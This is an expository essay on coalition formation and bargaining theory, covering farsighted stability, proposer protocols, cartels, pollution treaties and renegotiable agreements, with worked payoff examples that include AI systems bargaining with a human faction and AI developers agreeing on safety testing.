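In the original version, both players would prefer 10 each to 1 each, and the only obstacle is that A cannot rely on B to choose the equal outcome. If B could make a verifiable commitment to choose it, A would dissolve the arrangement and each would gain 9. A could then safely follow the hopeful chain, which is a mistake when players can't bind themselves.

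### Two ways to repair the chains

*Rational expectations and farsighted stability* (Dutta and Vohra, 2017) requires all players to share one forecast of what will follow each situation, regardless of how that situation came about. When a coalition moves, it must have no other move that all its members would prefer. The stable outcomes are those forecast to last. In a stricter version, no group that includes one of the expected movers can do better by making a different move.

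The game with one veto player fails this test if A's share stays fixed at 0.6. If a division gives A 0.8, B 0.2 and C nothing, B and C are supposed to walk out and then return to an agreement that gives A 0.6. For B to join the walkout, it must expect more than 0.2. The same walkout is supposed to happen if A gets 0.8, B nothing and C 0.2, and then C must expect more than 0.2. Only 0.4 is available for the two of them, so no single forecast of what follows the walkout can satisfy both conditions.

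Dutta and Vohra find other stable outcomes for this game. In one example of their solution, three outcomes are stable under the same forecast. All three players can cooperate, with 0.4 for A and 0.3 each for B and C, or A can pair with either B or C and take 0.7, leaving the partner 0.3. When all three cooperate, A would prefer a pair, but neither B nor C would gain by joining one because each would still get 0.3. When A has already paired with one of them, the other would like to get in but can't do so alone. So whether everyone is included depends on where the players start.

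Vohra and Ray allow the forecast to depend on what happened earlier, so players can respond differently to a situation if someone broke ranks to bring it about. In return they set a stricter standard, that no coalition at all may ever be able to do better by making a different move. They give two conditions under which a farsighted stable set meets it:

- If a player does better in one stable outcome than in another, some stable outcome holds that player to the lower payoff without giving anyone else less than the first outcome did.
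- No coalition that forms in one stable outcome gives all its members more than they get in another.

The first condition makes it possible to deny a player any reward for breaking ranks without harming the others.

One step of the paper's proof, as published in 2019, was wrong. *Maximality in the Farsighted Stable Set Revisited* (Newton, 2020) gives a counterexample to a lemma that the main theorem relies on, and an extra condition under which the lemma holds. Under this condition, what happens to the remaining members when others leave a coalition must not depend on how other players are grouped, what those players get, or which outsiders joined the members who left. This seems reasonable if coalitions have no effect on one another. It would be much harder to justify for rival firms or states, where the remaining players may do well or badly depending on who teams up with whom.

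The half-and-half outcomes of the majority game hold up better under these repairs than the fixed shares of the veto game. They satisfy both of Vohra and Ray's conditions and fit a single forecast, in which two players who each have less than half always move directly to half each. Neither can expect more, because no stable outcome gives anyone more than half. The prediction that a bare majority will shut out the rest is therefore more robust than most predictions about how a prize will be divided.

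### When fear of being next protects the weak

*Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, 2008) studies a setting in which nobody can make a binding promise. A group that holds more than half of the total power can expel everyone else, and the same rule then applies among the survivors. Each player wants above all to survive and, if it does, to hold as large a share of the remaining power as possible.

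Suppose players A, B and C have power 3, 4 and 5. The total is 12, so no player has a majority alone, but any pair does and could expel the third player. If A and B expelled C, B would hold 4 of the remaining 7 and could then expel A. A foresees this and refuses. Neither A nor B would join C, because the weaker member of any pair would be expelled next. All three therefore survive, even though none of them has promised anything.

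If a fourth player, D, joins with a power of 10, then A, B and C together have 12 of the new total of 22 and can expel D. None of the three then risks being expelled by the other two, because their coalition is stable, so D loses its place despite being the strongest player. Dutta and Vohra show that the stricter version of their solution gives the same predictions as this model, but farsighted stable sets without the repair do not.

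Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin do not consider binding promises between two players, but their example, in which A, B and C have power 3, 4 and 5, can be extended to include one. Suppose A and B sign a verifiable promise never to expel each other. The two can then expel C, because A no longer has to fear that B will expel it next. If players divide the spoils in proportion to their power, A's share rises from 25 to about 43 percent (3/12 to 3/7), and B's rises from 33 to about 57 percent. Each is also the other's best partner, since A would get only 37.5 percent with C, and B only about 44 percent. This suggests that a promise between two players can remove the protection that their distrust of each other gave the third.

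A promise among all three never to expel anyone would make C safe again, but A and B would each get less from it than from their promise to each other. C might try to outbid B by offering A half of the spoils. If players can make such offers, they are back in the majority game, where any two can take everything and it is uncertain which two will. But if only B and C can verify each other's promises, neither can trust an offer from A, so A is the player they can safely expel.

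## Theory: who gets invited when agreements are final

In several of the examples so far, a player leaves a partial agreement and everyone then signs a better one. Players who can bind themselves completely can rule this out. Suppose A and B sign an irreversible agreement, one that can't be changed even if both want to change it. C can't join them later, however much it would add, so it is left out unless it gets an offer before they sign.

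Theorists work out who gets an offer by modeling the negotiation as a series of proposals and responses. They must specify a protocol, the rules for who may propose an agreement, to whom, and what happens after a refusal. *Bargaining in Legislatures* (Baron and Ferejohn, 1989) stresses that outcomes depend on such rules. The games below have no externalities, and every player knows what each coalition is worth.

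### Offers, refusals and prices

In the standard model, one player proposes a coalition that includes itself and a division of that coalition's worth. The invited players respond in turn. If all of them accept, the coalition leaves the negotiation for good and the remaining players continue. If one refuses, the next proposal comes a period later, when every payoff is discounted by the factor δ.

Models differ in who makes that next proposal. In *A Noncooperative Theory of Coalitional Bargaining*, Chatterjee, Dutta and colleagues (1993) give it to the player who refused. Baron and Ferejohn choose each proposer at random, and so does Okada (1996) in *A Noncooperative Coalitional Bargaining Game with Random Proposers*. Refusing is much riskier when proposers are chosen at random, because the player who refuses may get no further offer.

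Take two players who divide a prize of 1 when the refuser proposes next. Let x be a player's price, the least it will accept. By refusing, a player can offer the other x one period later and keep 1 − x, which is worth δ(1 − x) today. Its price is therefore

x = δ(1 − x), which gives x = δ/(1 + δ).

At a discount factor (δ) of 0.9, the proposer keeps 0.53 and offers 0.47. The other player accepts at once, but their option to refuse determines the size of the offer. As δ approaches 1, the split approaches half and half.

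This calculation assumes that the least a player will accept doesn't depend on what happened earlier in the negotiation. With two players the assumption makes no difference, because the model has no other equilibrium payoffs. With three or more, Ray shows that patient players who react to the past could settle on almost any division, even one that wastes part of the prize, if they all expect that anyone who departs from the plan will end up with nothing. Most theorists avoid this problem by making the same assumption, though Ray concedes that the number of other equilibria is "not exactly a justification" for doing so.

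### Dividing a prize that any majority can take

In the majority game, suppose a player who refuses an offer proposes next. A needs only one of the other two players as a partner, say B. If B refuses, it can make the same kind of offer to A or C, so the smallest share B will accept is again δ/(1 + δ). Two patient players split the prize about equally and the third gets nothing, as in the half-and-half outcomes of the farsighted models.

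Now suppose each player is equally likely to be the proposer in every period. Before each draw, the three players have the same prospects and their expected shares add up to the whole prize, so each expects a third. A player who refuses an offer returns to that position one period later, so it will accept δ/3. The proposer gives this to one partner and keeps 1 − δ/3. At a discount factor of 0.9, the proposer gets 0.7 and the partner 0.3. For very patient players, the shares are about two thirds and one third, and the third player still gets nothing.

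The partner accepts a third because refusing would also get it a third on average. In the next round, it would be equally likely to propose and keep two thirds, be offered a third again, or be left out and get nothing.

In *Predictability and Power*, Ali et al. (2023) give the usual explanation for this inequality: only one person at a time can make a proposal. The proposer's advantage is greater in larger groups. In a legislature of 101 members, a proposer needs 50 other votes, can win each by offering about 1/101 of the budget, and keeps just over half.

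Letting others amend a proposal weakens the proposer but can delay agreement. Britz and Gersbach (2026), in *Open Rule Legislative Bargaining*, study a model in which a second member, drawn at random, must either endorse the proposal, which sends it to a vote, or replace it with an amendment, which adds a round of bargaining. A proposer could prevent amendments by making generous offers to everyone, but that would leave less for itself. It usually makes generous offers to only some members and risks one of the others being drawn. The resulting delay can be so harmful that every member would expect to do better without amendments. Small groups face less delay and share more equally, so Britz and Gersbach suggest letting a small representative committee bargain with amendments and then putting its decision to a yes-or-no vote.

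### Leaving out someone useful

In Ray and Vohra's variant of the majority game, a pair can still take 1, but adding the third player raises the total to 1 + ε, where ε is less than 0.5.

Suppose ε is 0.2 and the player who refuses an offer makes the next one. The proposer must then give a partner about 0.5. Including the third player as well would mean giving away about another 0.5 to gain only 0.2, so no proposer does it. The players forgo the extra 0.2 even though they are fully informed and can sign any agreement.

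Nobody offers the third player 0.1, even though it would rather have 0.1 than nothing, because any player who gets an offer can refuse it and make the next proposal, which is worth about 0.5. The others could include the third player for a small share only if it could give up its right to refuse and propose.

Ray and Vohra use a simpler protocol to measure how much the need to share matters. Chance picks a ringleader, who forms any coalition it likes, and nobody can refuse. A fraction k of the coalition's worth must go to all members in equal parts, including the ringleader, who also keeps the rest. With one partner, the ringleader gets 1 − k + k/2, or 1 − k/2. With both, it gets (1 + ε)(1 − k + k/3), or (1 + ε)(1 − 2k/3). It therefore includes everyone when

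(1 + ε)(1 − 2k/3) ≥ 1 − k/2.

Multiplying by 6 and collecting the terms in k gives 6ε ≥ k(1 + 4ε), or

k ≤ 6ε/(1 + 4ε).

If ε is 0.2, the threshold is two thirds, so a ringleader who must share less than that fraction of the total equally includes everyone. One who doesn't have to share at all keeps the whole 1.2. A ringleader who must share everything equally would get 0.5 in a pair but only 0.4 in a group of three, so it picks a pair. If ε is only 0.05, the threshold falls to a quarter, and a ringleader who must share more than that leaves the third player out. A rule that makes members treat each other equally can therefore give them a reason to admit fewer members.

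### Worth per head

Ray and Vohra derive a general condition from the same comparison. For patient players to all join one coalition immediately, no matter who proposes first, no smaller group can be worth more per member than the full group. This condition applies to any protocol in which a player who rejects a proposal has some chance, however small, of making the next one.

To see why, suppose that n players are worth W together and that every proposer invites all of them. Each player then has the same prospects after refusing, so they all have the same price, which for patient players is close to an equal share, W/n. The proposer also keeps about W/n. Now take a smaller group of s players that is worth w. One of its members could invite only that group, pay the other s − 1 members W/n each, and keep

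w − (s − 1)W/n.

This exceeds W/n whenever w/s does. So if the smaller group is worth more per head, its members would leave the others out when they propose, which contradicts the assumption that every proposer invites everyone.

The condition is stricter than requiring a non-empty core. Ray gives the example of an employer who can produce 1 with either of two workers and, say, 1.2 with both, while no other group can produce anything. The core contains divisions such as 0.8 for the employer and 0.2 for each worker. But the employer and one worker produce 0.5 per head, while all three together produce only 0.4 per head. If whoever rejects an offer makes the next one, the employer and one worker split 1 about equally and the other worker stays unemployed, no matter who proposes first.

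An empty core, as with a joint prize of 1.2, is a worse sign because it means no first proposer includes everyone when players are patient. This follows from Ray's proof that, in games where merging coalitions always adds value, patient players end up with a division in the core if even one first proposer includes everyone.

Chatterjee and colleagues also found that players may delay agreement on purpose. Ray gives an example with three strong players and one weak one. Any two strong players are worth 100 together, a strong player and the weak player are worth 50, and larger groups are worth nothing. A strong player can get about 50 by pairing with another strong player, so the weak player would have to offer nearly all of their joint 50 to attract one. It does better to make an offer that it knows will be rejected. Two strong players then pair up, leaving the third with only the weak player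 as a partner, and the weak player gets about 25. Ray advises against taking the delay itself too seriously, since it would disappear if the protocol let the weak player pass its turn.

### Two AI systems and a human faction

Suppose two AI systems, A and B, are worth 10 together, and adding a human faction, H, raises the total to 12. Every other coalition is worth 0. The pair is worth 5 per member, while the coalition of all three is worth only 4 per member, so at least one of the three would leave someone out if it proposed first.

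The core contains every division of the 12 that gives A and B at least 10 between them, such as 5 each for A and B and 2 for H.

Let the refuser propose next, and let m be the price of A and of B. If A refuses an offer, it can propose a deal with B alone and keep 10 − m, so

m = δ(10 − m), which gives m = 10δ/(1 + δ).

For patient players this is about 5. H can produce nothing without both A and B, so when H proposes it must pay m to each, and it keeps

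12 − 2m = (12 − 8δ)/(1 + δ),

or about 2. H's own price is δ times this amount.

At a discount factor of 0.9, A and B will each accept no less than 4.74, and H will accept no less than 2.27. Since H adds only 2, A and B each do better by leaving it out. If either of them proposes first, they split 10 about equally, H gets nothing, and the 2 that H would have added is lost. If H proposes first, it offers about 5 to each of the others and keeps about 2, with no loss. If the first proposer is picked at random, H's expected share is about 0.67 and the average loss is about 1.33.

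H must be offered more than 2 to join at every discount factor between 0.25 and 1, so the pair forms throughout that range. But the proposer gains less from excluding H as the players become more patient. The gain is 0.27 at a discount factor of 0.9 and 0.03 at 0.99, although the group still loses 2. A little goodwill toward H, or a small penalty for leaving it out, would reverse the outcome. In the game with a joint prize of 1.2, a patient proposer gains about 0.3 by excluding the third player, so such a small change would not be enough.

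H's right to make a counteroffer means that A and B would have to give it too large a share to include it. If H could prove in advance that it would accept 1, A and B could include it and get about 5.5 each. H would then get 1 instead of nothing when A or B proposes first. This assumes that A and B make no advance commitments themselves.

H keeps the whole extra 2 when it proposes because, in Ray's model, a player's outside option only sets a minimum on its share. If two players divide 1 and one of them could get 0.4 elsewhere, they still split it equally, but if that player could get 0.7 elsewhere, it gets exactly 0.7. An equal split of 12 would give each player 4, but A and B can each get 5 by agreeing with each other, so H must offer each of them 5 and no more. Other bargaining theories equally divide what remains after each player receives the value of its outside option, and Ray considers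 the choice largely a matter of taste.

### The same parties under other rules

The worths of A, B and H stay the same in the table below, and only the protocol changes. The payoffs are approximate averages for very patient players.

| Protocol | Who joins | A and B each get | H gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuser proposes next, A or B starts | A and B | 5 | 0 |
| Refuser proposes next, H starts | All three | 5 | 2 |
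| Random proposers with equal chances | Almost always all three | 5 | 2 |
| Random proposers, H chosen one time in twelve | All three | 5.5 | 1 |
| Every offer must include everyone still bargaining; a proposer whose offer fails may have to leave | All three | 5.67 | 0.67 |
| Nothing can happen without H's consent | All three | 4 | 4 |

When proposers are chosen at random, H has less to gain by refusing an offer. If A and B never invited H, it could expect only about 0.67 from the next round, so they would gain by including it. If they always invited H, it could expect 4, which is more than it adds. In equilibrium, A and B invite H just often enough that the least it will accept is exactly 2, the amount it adds, so they gain nothing by leaving it out. They invite it about 81 percent of the time at a discount factor of 0.9 and about 98 percent at 0.99.

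Okada (2011), in *Coalitional bargaining games with random proposers*, finds the same pattern in wage bargaining between an employer and several workers. Some workers may remain unemployed, but all of them find work when the players are patient enough. If AI agents can bargain very quickly, choosing proposers at random would therefore almost eliminate the loss in the A, B and H example. Fast bargaining doesn't help under the refuser-proposes rule, because A and B still gain slightly by excluding H.

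H's chance of proposing also affects its share. If H proposes one time in twelve and A and B split the other proposals equally, H expects only 1, although A and B always include it because it adds 2. *Noncooperative selection of the core* (2002) shows that when a game has a non-empty core, each division in the core is the unique expected outcome of some game with random proposers. In *A Continuous-Time Model of Multilateral Bargaining* (2013), Ambrus and Lu let players make offers at random moments before a deadline. They show that if the players are patient, the deadline is distant and the game is convex, varying how often each player can propose produces exactly the divisions in the core. A game is convex if a player adds at least as much to a larger group as to a smaller one. The game with A, B and H is convex, so H could get anything from 0 to 2, and whoever sets how often each player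 proposes would largely determine its share.

Random draws are less effective when the core is empty. With a joint prize of 1.2 and pairs worth 1, proposers still form a pair, because the third player would demand more than the 0.2 it adds. With a joint prize of 1.4, Ray calculates that proposers include everyone three-quarters of the time in the most efficient equilibrium. This equilibrium requires players to leave out anyone who has just refused, unless they are forming the full group. Under the refuser-proposes rule, proposers would form a pair every time.

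Kawamori (2006), in *Noncooperative Coalitional Bargaining with Generalized Selection of Proposers*, treats the two protocols as extremes of one model, in which each party's chance of proposing next depends on who refused the last offer. This may be closer to real negotiations, where a party that refuses an offer is often likely, but not certain, to make the next one. Few real negotiations have a fixed protocol, so the worth-per-head condition, which holds under many protocols, is a better guide than any exact division.

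### Rules that force inclusion

*Bargaining and value* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 1996) describes a procedure that includes everyone. As Ray and Vohra explain, each proposer must address all the players still bargaining, and a proposer whose offer fails may have to leave the negotiation. Each player then expects to get its Shapley value, which is the average amount it adds to the total over all the orders in which the players could arrive. H adds 2 if it arrives last, which happens in a third of the orders, and nothing otherwise, so its value is 0.67. A and B get 5.67 each.

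H expects about as much from this procedure as from the refuser-proposes rule with a random first proposer. A and B each gain about 0.67, so all the value saved goes to them. They would have good reason to accept the procedure and no reason to sign a separate deal for 10 first, because together they expect 11.33.

The procedure is much less secure when the core is empty. With a joint prize of 1.2, it gives each player 0.4, so any two players expect 0.8 together but could get 1 by signing a private agreement before it starts. This is easier when binding agreements take little effort to make. Ray and Vohra point out that such procedures achieve efficiency by preventing proposers from choosing their own partners, so someone would have to enforce that restriction.

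Ray and Vohra also describe a procedure by Xue and Zhang in which all players bid on every possible next step, and the step with the highest total bid goes ahead. H could then bid for an agreement among all three even when A or B would otherwise have made the offer. This procedure has at least one efficient equilibrium, even when agreements are irreversible.

A veto would be worth more to H than any of these procedures. If A and B could produce nothing without H's consent, all three would have equal bargaining power and patient players would get 4 each. But A and B would then get 8 together, less than the 10 they could get without H, so they would try to avoid giving it a veto. To have one, H would need to control something A and B cannot do without, such as their electricity supply or a legal permit they cannot evade. A right to vote in the negotiation would not be enough if A and B could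 sign and carry out their own agreement elsewhere.

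## Theory: cartels, treaties and other coalitions that affect outsiders

When A, B and H bargained, a player left out of the agreement got nothing, because those games had no externalities. Many real coalitions change what outsiders get. A treaty that cleans the air also helps states that never signed it, and a cartel that raises prices helps rivals that didn't join. A player may prefer to stay out, even if the others would offer it an equal share.

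### Final agreements and the free rider

In the clean-air table, each player gets 12 if all three cooperate and 6 if nobody does. If only two cooperate, they get 7 each and the outsider gets 16. Suppose agreements are irreversible and A moves first. A permanently commits to acting alone, so B and C can no longer get 12 each. They pair up because that gives them 7 each instead of 6, and A gets 16.

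Payments don't solve the problem. B and C could afford to pay A to join, but until someone commits, either of them could stay out as easily as A. If the player who refuses an offer moves next, patient players will each demand about 16 to join, so a proposer who paid both of the others would keep only about 4 of the total of 36.

Faster bargaining makes full cooperation less likely here because players lose less by refusing an offer and waiting for another. If every proposer invites everyone, the least a player will accept, m, satisfies m = δ(36 − 2m), and the proposer keeps 36/(1 + 2δ). The proposer gets at least the 16 it would get by staying out only if the discount factor δ is 0.625 or less. Impatient players would therefore all cooperate, while patient players would end up with a free rider.

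The losses in the last section arose because proposers had to share with the partners they invited. An example from Ray and Vohra removes that cause by letting the founder of each coalition keep its whole worth. There are six players, and only three ways of grouping them produce anything:

| Coalitions | Worth of each | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Two trios | 4 and 4 | 8 |
| A trio, a pair and a single player | 2, 5 and 0.5 | 7.5 |
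| Two pairs and two single players | 3, 3, 0.5 and 0.5 | 7 |

If the first founder forms a trio, the next one prefers a pair worth 5 to a trio worth 4, which reduces the first trio's worth to 2. The first founder therefore forms a pair, then the second does too, and the total is 7 instead of 8. Nobody had to share anything, so the loss comes entirely from the effect of one coalition on another.

### Predicting the sizes of coalitions

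A player who thinks of staying out needs to predict how all the others will group themselves. Ray and Vohra (1999), in *A Theory of Endogenous Coalition Structures*, give a procedure for doing this when the players are identical and agreements are irreversible. It starts from the end of the negotiation:

1. If only one player has yet to sign anything, it stays alone.
2. If two players remain, the proposer either stays alone or forms a pair, whichever gives the higher worth per head, given the coalitions that have already formed.
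3. If three remain, the proposer considers coalitions of one, two and three. For each size, it uses the earlier steps to predict what the remaining players will do, and it picks the size with the highest worth per head in the grouping that results. If two sizes tie, it picks the larger.
4. The same calculation covers four remaining players, then five, and so on up to the full number.

As in the last section, patient players who can refuse an offer and propose next end up with nearly equal shares, so the proposer does best by choosing the coalition with the largest average share. In the clean-air game, the average share is 16 for a player who stays alone, 7 in a pair and 12 in a coalition of all three, so the first player stays alone and the other two pair up.

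The procedure also applies to coalitions that harm outsiders. Suppose three players get 8 each if they all join together and 6 each if they all stay apart, while a pair gets 10 each and leaves the outsider 2. The first proposer forms a pair, because that gives it 10, compared with 8 in the group of three and 2 alone. As in the clean-air game, two players sign and some value is lost (2 out of 24). But here the agreement harms the outsider, who would have preferred to join.

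Ray and Vohra also show when bargaining produces the predicted coalition sizes. They assume that players are patient and that whoever refuses an offer proposes next. The predicted sizes then form in any equilibrium where each stage has some chance of an acceptable proposal. Such an equilibrium exists if the predicted worth per head never rises from one coalition to the next. Under a stronger version of this condition, no other equilibrium exists in which strategies ignore past offers. Ray shows that the same sizes can arise under many other bargaining protocols if worth per head strictly falls and a player who refuses an offer has some chance of proposing next and can always leave alone.

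Players may stall when worth per head rises from one coalition to the next. In one of their examples with five players, the procedure predicts that four players form a coalition worth 6, or 1.5 each, and the outsider gets 2. Each player would rather be the outsider. But a player who leaves at the start gets nothing, because three of the others then form a coalition and the last one stays alone. To get the 2, a player has to stay in the negotiation and make offers it knows the others will refuse, until those four have signed without it. The same game has another equilibrium, with a coalition of three and a coalition of two, so the procedure's prediction is no longer reliable.

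### A cartel of nine and one outsider

Firms that compete in quantities each decide how much to produce, and the price falls as total output rises. A group of firms that sets its output jointly acts as a single firm. In suitable units, if the industry consists of m independent groups, each group earns

1/(m + 1)².

A group's earnings therefore depend on how many rival groups it faces and not on how many firms it contains.

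With three firms, a full cartel earns 1/4, or 1/12 per firm. If one firm left and the other two stayed together, the firm that left would earn 1/9 and the other two would share 1/9, or 1/18 each. But those two would each earn 1/16 if they split up, so they would split up. The firm that left would then also earn 1/16, less than the 1/12 it earned in the cartel, so the full cartel holds.

With ten firms, a smaller cartel can survive. The last column of the table shows what customers gain from the market, which is the value of the goods to them minus what they pay.

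| Grouping | Each outsider earns | Each cartel member earns | All ten firms earn | Customers gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartel of ten | – | 1/40 | 0.250 | 0.125 |
| Cartel of nine | 1/9 | 1/81 | 0.222 | 0.222 |
| Cartel of eight | 1/16 | 1/128 | 0.188 | 0.281 |
| No cartel | 1/121 | – | 0.083 | 0.413 |

The first firm to move stays out and earns 1/9, more than four times its share of a full cartel's profit. The other nine firms earn 1/81 each by staying together, more than the 1/121 each would earn if all ten competed.

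A second firm would also leave if the other eight stayed together, since it would then earn 1/16. But those eight would earn only 1/128 each, less than the 1/121 they could earn apart, so their cartel would break up. The second firm would then earn 1/121 instead of the 1/81 it earns by staying, so it stays. Together the ten firms earn a ninth less than a full cartel would. They cannot avoid this loss by paying the outsider to join before anyone commits, because each of the ten would want 1/9 and a full cartel has only 1/4 to divide.

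Francis Bloch first found this pattern, in work published in 1996 that assumed members share equally. Ray and Vohra derive the equal shares from the bargaining and prove that no other coalition sizes are possible in their model. All firms join the cartel if there are four or fewer, but some always stay out if there are more. By the same rule, eight firms out of 100 would stay out, and the industry would earn only 36 percent of what a full cartel could. Ray argues that the loss cannot be too large, because someone could always propose an equal split among all firms. That option guarantees an equal share to the firm that moves first, but it does little for the rest in a large industry.

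The outcome that is efficient for the firms is bad for their customers. When the cartel grows from nine firms to ten, the firms gain 0.028 and customers lose 0.097. The full cartel counts as the grand coalition only because the model doesn't include customers as players. An agreement among all AI systems or all AI companies may likewise be efficient for its members and harmful to everyone else.

### Treaties among many parties

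*Coalitional Power and Public Goods* (Ray and Vohra 2001) applies the procedure to pollution. Each region can reduce pollution by z units at a cost to itself of z²/2, and every unit is worth 1 to every region. A coalition of s regions counts the benefit to all its members, so each member reduces pollution by s units and the coalition reduces it by s² in total. A region's payoff is the total reduction by all regions minus its own cost.

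If all four regions cooperate, each gets 16 − 8 = 8. If one stays out, the other three together reduce pollution by 9 units and the outsider reduces it by 1. The outsider then gets 9.5 and the others get 5.5 each. The other three have nothing to gain by splitting up, so the first region to move stays out. Giving all four regions the 9.5 that an outsider gets would take 38, but full cooperation yields only 32.

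With five regions, all of them cooperate. If one left, the other four would face the problem just described, and one of them would stay out too. The region that left first would then get 10.5, less than the 12.5 it gets from full cooperation. But full cooperation could break down if four of the regions had already committed to staying together whatever the fifth did. The fifth would then get 16.5 by staying out, and the four would get 9 each.

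All the regions cooperate when there are 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13 or 20 of them, and at intervals after that. These numbers depend on the cost formula and on the regions being identical, so we can infer little from them about any real treaty. Some of the broader results hold for other cost formulas. When the regions don't all cooperate, no two coalitions have the same size, and the largest contains more than half of the regions. With the costs used here, the regions always get at least a third of the total benefit available.

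For 100 regions, the rule gives coalitions of 1, 5, 20 and 74, which form in that order. Together, the regions then get about 77 percent of the benefit they would get from full cooperation. Only the members of the largest coalition do worse than they would under full cooperation, getting 3,164 each instead of 5,000. The other 26 regions each get more than 5,700.

Other economists reached much gloomier conclusions about treaties. Biancardi and Di Liddo (2008) explain that, without an international authority, a treaty must be self-enforcing, so states need a reason both to join and to remain. In a 1993 model of pollution control by Carlo Carraro and Domenico Siniscalco, a state that leaves expects the remaining coalitions to stay as they are. Suppose the 100 regions expect this too, and only one treaty is possible. A member of a treaty with s signatories then wants to stay only if

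s²/2 ≥ (s − 1)² + 1/2.

This holds for three signatories but not for four, however many regions there are. Scott Barrett reached a similar result in his 1994 work on self-enforcing treaties. He found that many states may sign, but mainly when full cooperation would achieve little more than they achieve separately.

Enforcement would not enlarge such a treaty. A region that expects three others to sign can compare the same two payoffs before joining, and it will stay out for the same reason that a fourth signatory would leave.

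Parkash Chander and Henry Tulkens made the opposite assumption in 1997, that when some players leave, all the others split up and act alone. A single region that left full cooperation would then get 99.5 instead of 5,000, so nobody would leave. Predictions for the same 100 regions therefore range from almost no cooperation to full cooperation:

| What a region expects if it stays out | Treaties that form | Share of the possible benefit |
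|---|---|---|
| The others stay together | One treaty with 3 signatories | 2% |
| The others regroup in their own interest | Coalitions of 1, 5, 20 and 74 | 77% |
| The others all act alone | One treaty with 100 signatories | 100% |

With no treaty, the regions would also get about 2 percent. Ray and Vohra defend the middle assumption because it requires regions to predict what the others would actually want to do. It is the most reasonable of the three when nobody has committed to a response in advance, but it requires every region to foresee a long sequence of decisions, which real governments may not manage.

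### Deciding whether to join at the same time

In the models so far, players can see who has already committed. In work published in 2000, Avinash Dixit and Mancur Olson examined what happens when people decide simultaneously whether to join an agreement. Those who join then make the best decision for their group and share the cost equally.

Suppose a project costs 15 and is worth 10 to each of three people, whether or not they pay for it. Two people splitting the cost are enough to make it worthwhile. In one type of equilibrium, exactly two join, but any of the three could be the free rider. In another, each joins with probability one half. Someone who joins then gets nothing if neither of the others joins, 2.5 if one does and 5 if both do, for an average of 2.5. Someone who stays out gets 10 if both others join, which happens a quarter of the time, so the average is also 2.5. In this second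 equilibrium the project goes ahead only half the time, although it is worth 30 in total and costs 15.

Ray and Vohra report that Dixit and Olson found very large losses from this kind of chance in large groups. If people instead commit one after another, and everyone can see who has committed, the last few know that the project depends on them. A coalition just large enough to pay for the project forms, and the others benefit without contributing. This outcome is efficient even though the agreement leaves some people out. Verifiable commitments would help because they let people see whether enough others have joined.

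### An illustration with AI developers

Suppose three AI developers consider a permanent agreement to spend more on safety testing and to publish the results. Their payoffs in this illustration are taken from the clean-air table, not measured from real developers. One developer stays out, uses the published results and saves the cost of producing them. If the other two can prove to each other that they will keep testing, the outsider can also count on them to continue.

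The outcome changes if an outsider can hurt the signatories. It might take customers from two signatories while they test, leaving each with 5 instead of 7. The two would do better without an agreement, at 6 each, so they would not sign unless the third developer did too. A developer that stayed out would then get 6 instead of 16, so all three would sign and get 12 each. Something similar might happen if any one developer could cause a catastrophe, because testing by the other two would then protect them very little.

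This depends on the outsider doing badly when nobody signs. A developer that expects to win an unrestricted race may value having no agreement at more than 12. It would then refuse to sign even if its refusal caused the agreement to collapse, so the others would have to offer it more than an equal share.

### Can foresight bring the outsider back?

The outsider keeps its advantage only if the others cannot undo their own agreement. *Equilibrium Binding Agreements* (Ray and Vohra, 1997) assumes that coalitions can break up but that their members cannot form new ones with outsiders. Under this rule, when payments are impossible, full cooperation in the clean-air game is unstable, while each arrangement with one free rider is stable.

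*Coalitions, Agreements and Efficiency* (Diamantoudi and Xue, 2002) drops this restriction and lets any group of players make a new agreement. Suppose A is the outsider with 16, and B and C have 7 each. B can leave the pair and temporarily accept 6. This also reduces A's payoff to 6, so all three would now gain from an agreement that gives them 12 each. If B expects this agreement, it has a reason to leave, and full cooperation becomes stable in the farsighted sense.

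The result extends well beyond three players. Ray and Vohra explain that full cooperation is stable by itself if it is efficient, everyone prefers it to everyone acting alone, and in every other arrangement at least one member of some coalition would prefer full cooperation. The ten-firm cartel and the pollution treaties satisfy the last two conditions. For example, members of the cartel of nine earn 1/81 each and would earn 1/40 each in a cartel of ten.

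This shows that full cooperation can last, but not that it will come about, because each arrangement with a free rider also passes the test. Suppose B is the outsider and A has 7. A can walk out, wait for all three to sign, and then leave again to become the outsider. The plan works only if A gets to leave before B or C does, and the definition of farsighted stability lets A assume that it will. Diamantoudi and Xue find that when the two conditions fail, every stable outcome may be inefficient.

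None of this helps if B and C have signed an irreversible agreement, because B then can't leave and A can safely keep its 16.

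## Theory: agreements that can be changed, ended or bought out

Few real agreements are as final as the one in the clean-air game, which let the outsider keep its 16. Firms merge and later sell off divisions, and customs unions admit countries they once left out. Ray and Vohra therefore also study renegotiable agreements, which last until their signatories consent to replace them, and agreements that expire after a fixed time.

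Renegotiation can recover value that is lost when agreements can't be changed. This works fairly reliably when coalitions don't affect outsiders, although the players who sign first may keep most of the gain. When they do affect outsiders, players may remain in a bad agreement, cycle through the same agreements, or create bad agreements so that others will pay to end them.

### Letting the outsider in later

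In the earlier example, two AI systems, A and B, are worth 10 together, and adding a human faction, H, raises the total to 12. When agreements were final and whoever refused a proposal made the next one, A and B left H out whenever one of them proposed first.

Now suppose agreements can be renegotiated. A and B sign first and take 5 each. They can then invite H without risking those shares. H can't tempt either of them away, because ending their agreement requires the consent of both, and if talks with H fail, they still have 5 each. The three therefore bargain only over the extra 2.

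All three must consent to the new agreement. Let s be the least that any of them will accept out of the extra 2. A player who refuses an offer can propose one period later, give s to each of the others and keep 2 − 2s, so

s = δ(2 − 2s), which gives s = 2δ/(1 + 2δ).

For patient players, s is close to two thirds, so A and B each get about 5.67 and H gets about 0.67. All three end up in the coalition, and together they lose only what H would have added while A and B were on their own.

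H still expects 0.67, the same as with final agreements and a random first proposer. Under those agreements, the three together lost 1.33 on average. Renegotiation avoids that loss, and A and B share the whole gain. H no longer benefits from proposing first, because A and B would turn down 5 each if they could sign together and expect 5.67 each.

H can lose from renegotiation. When every proposer was chosen at random and agreements were final, H got about 2, because A and B had only one opportunity to gain what H adds. If they can bring H in later, they can sign with each other first, and H's share falls to about 0.67.

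The same steps work when the core is empty. If the prize for all three players is 1.2, two of them first sign an agreement worth 1 and then admit the third. By the same calculation, the first two get about 0.57 each and the third gets about 0.07.

Economists have studied this gradual route since at least *A Theory of Gradual Coalition Formation* (1998). *Coalition Formation with Binding Agreements* (Hyndman and Ray, 2007) proves the most general result, which is that in games without externalities, players who can renegotiate binding agreements eventually settle on an efficient outcome, even if their strategies depend on what happened earlier.

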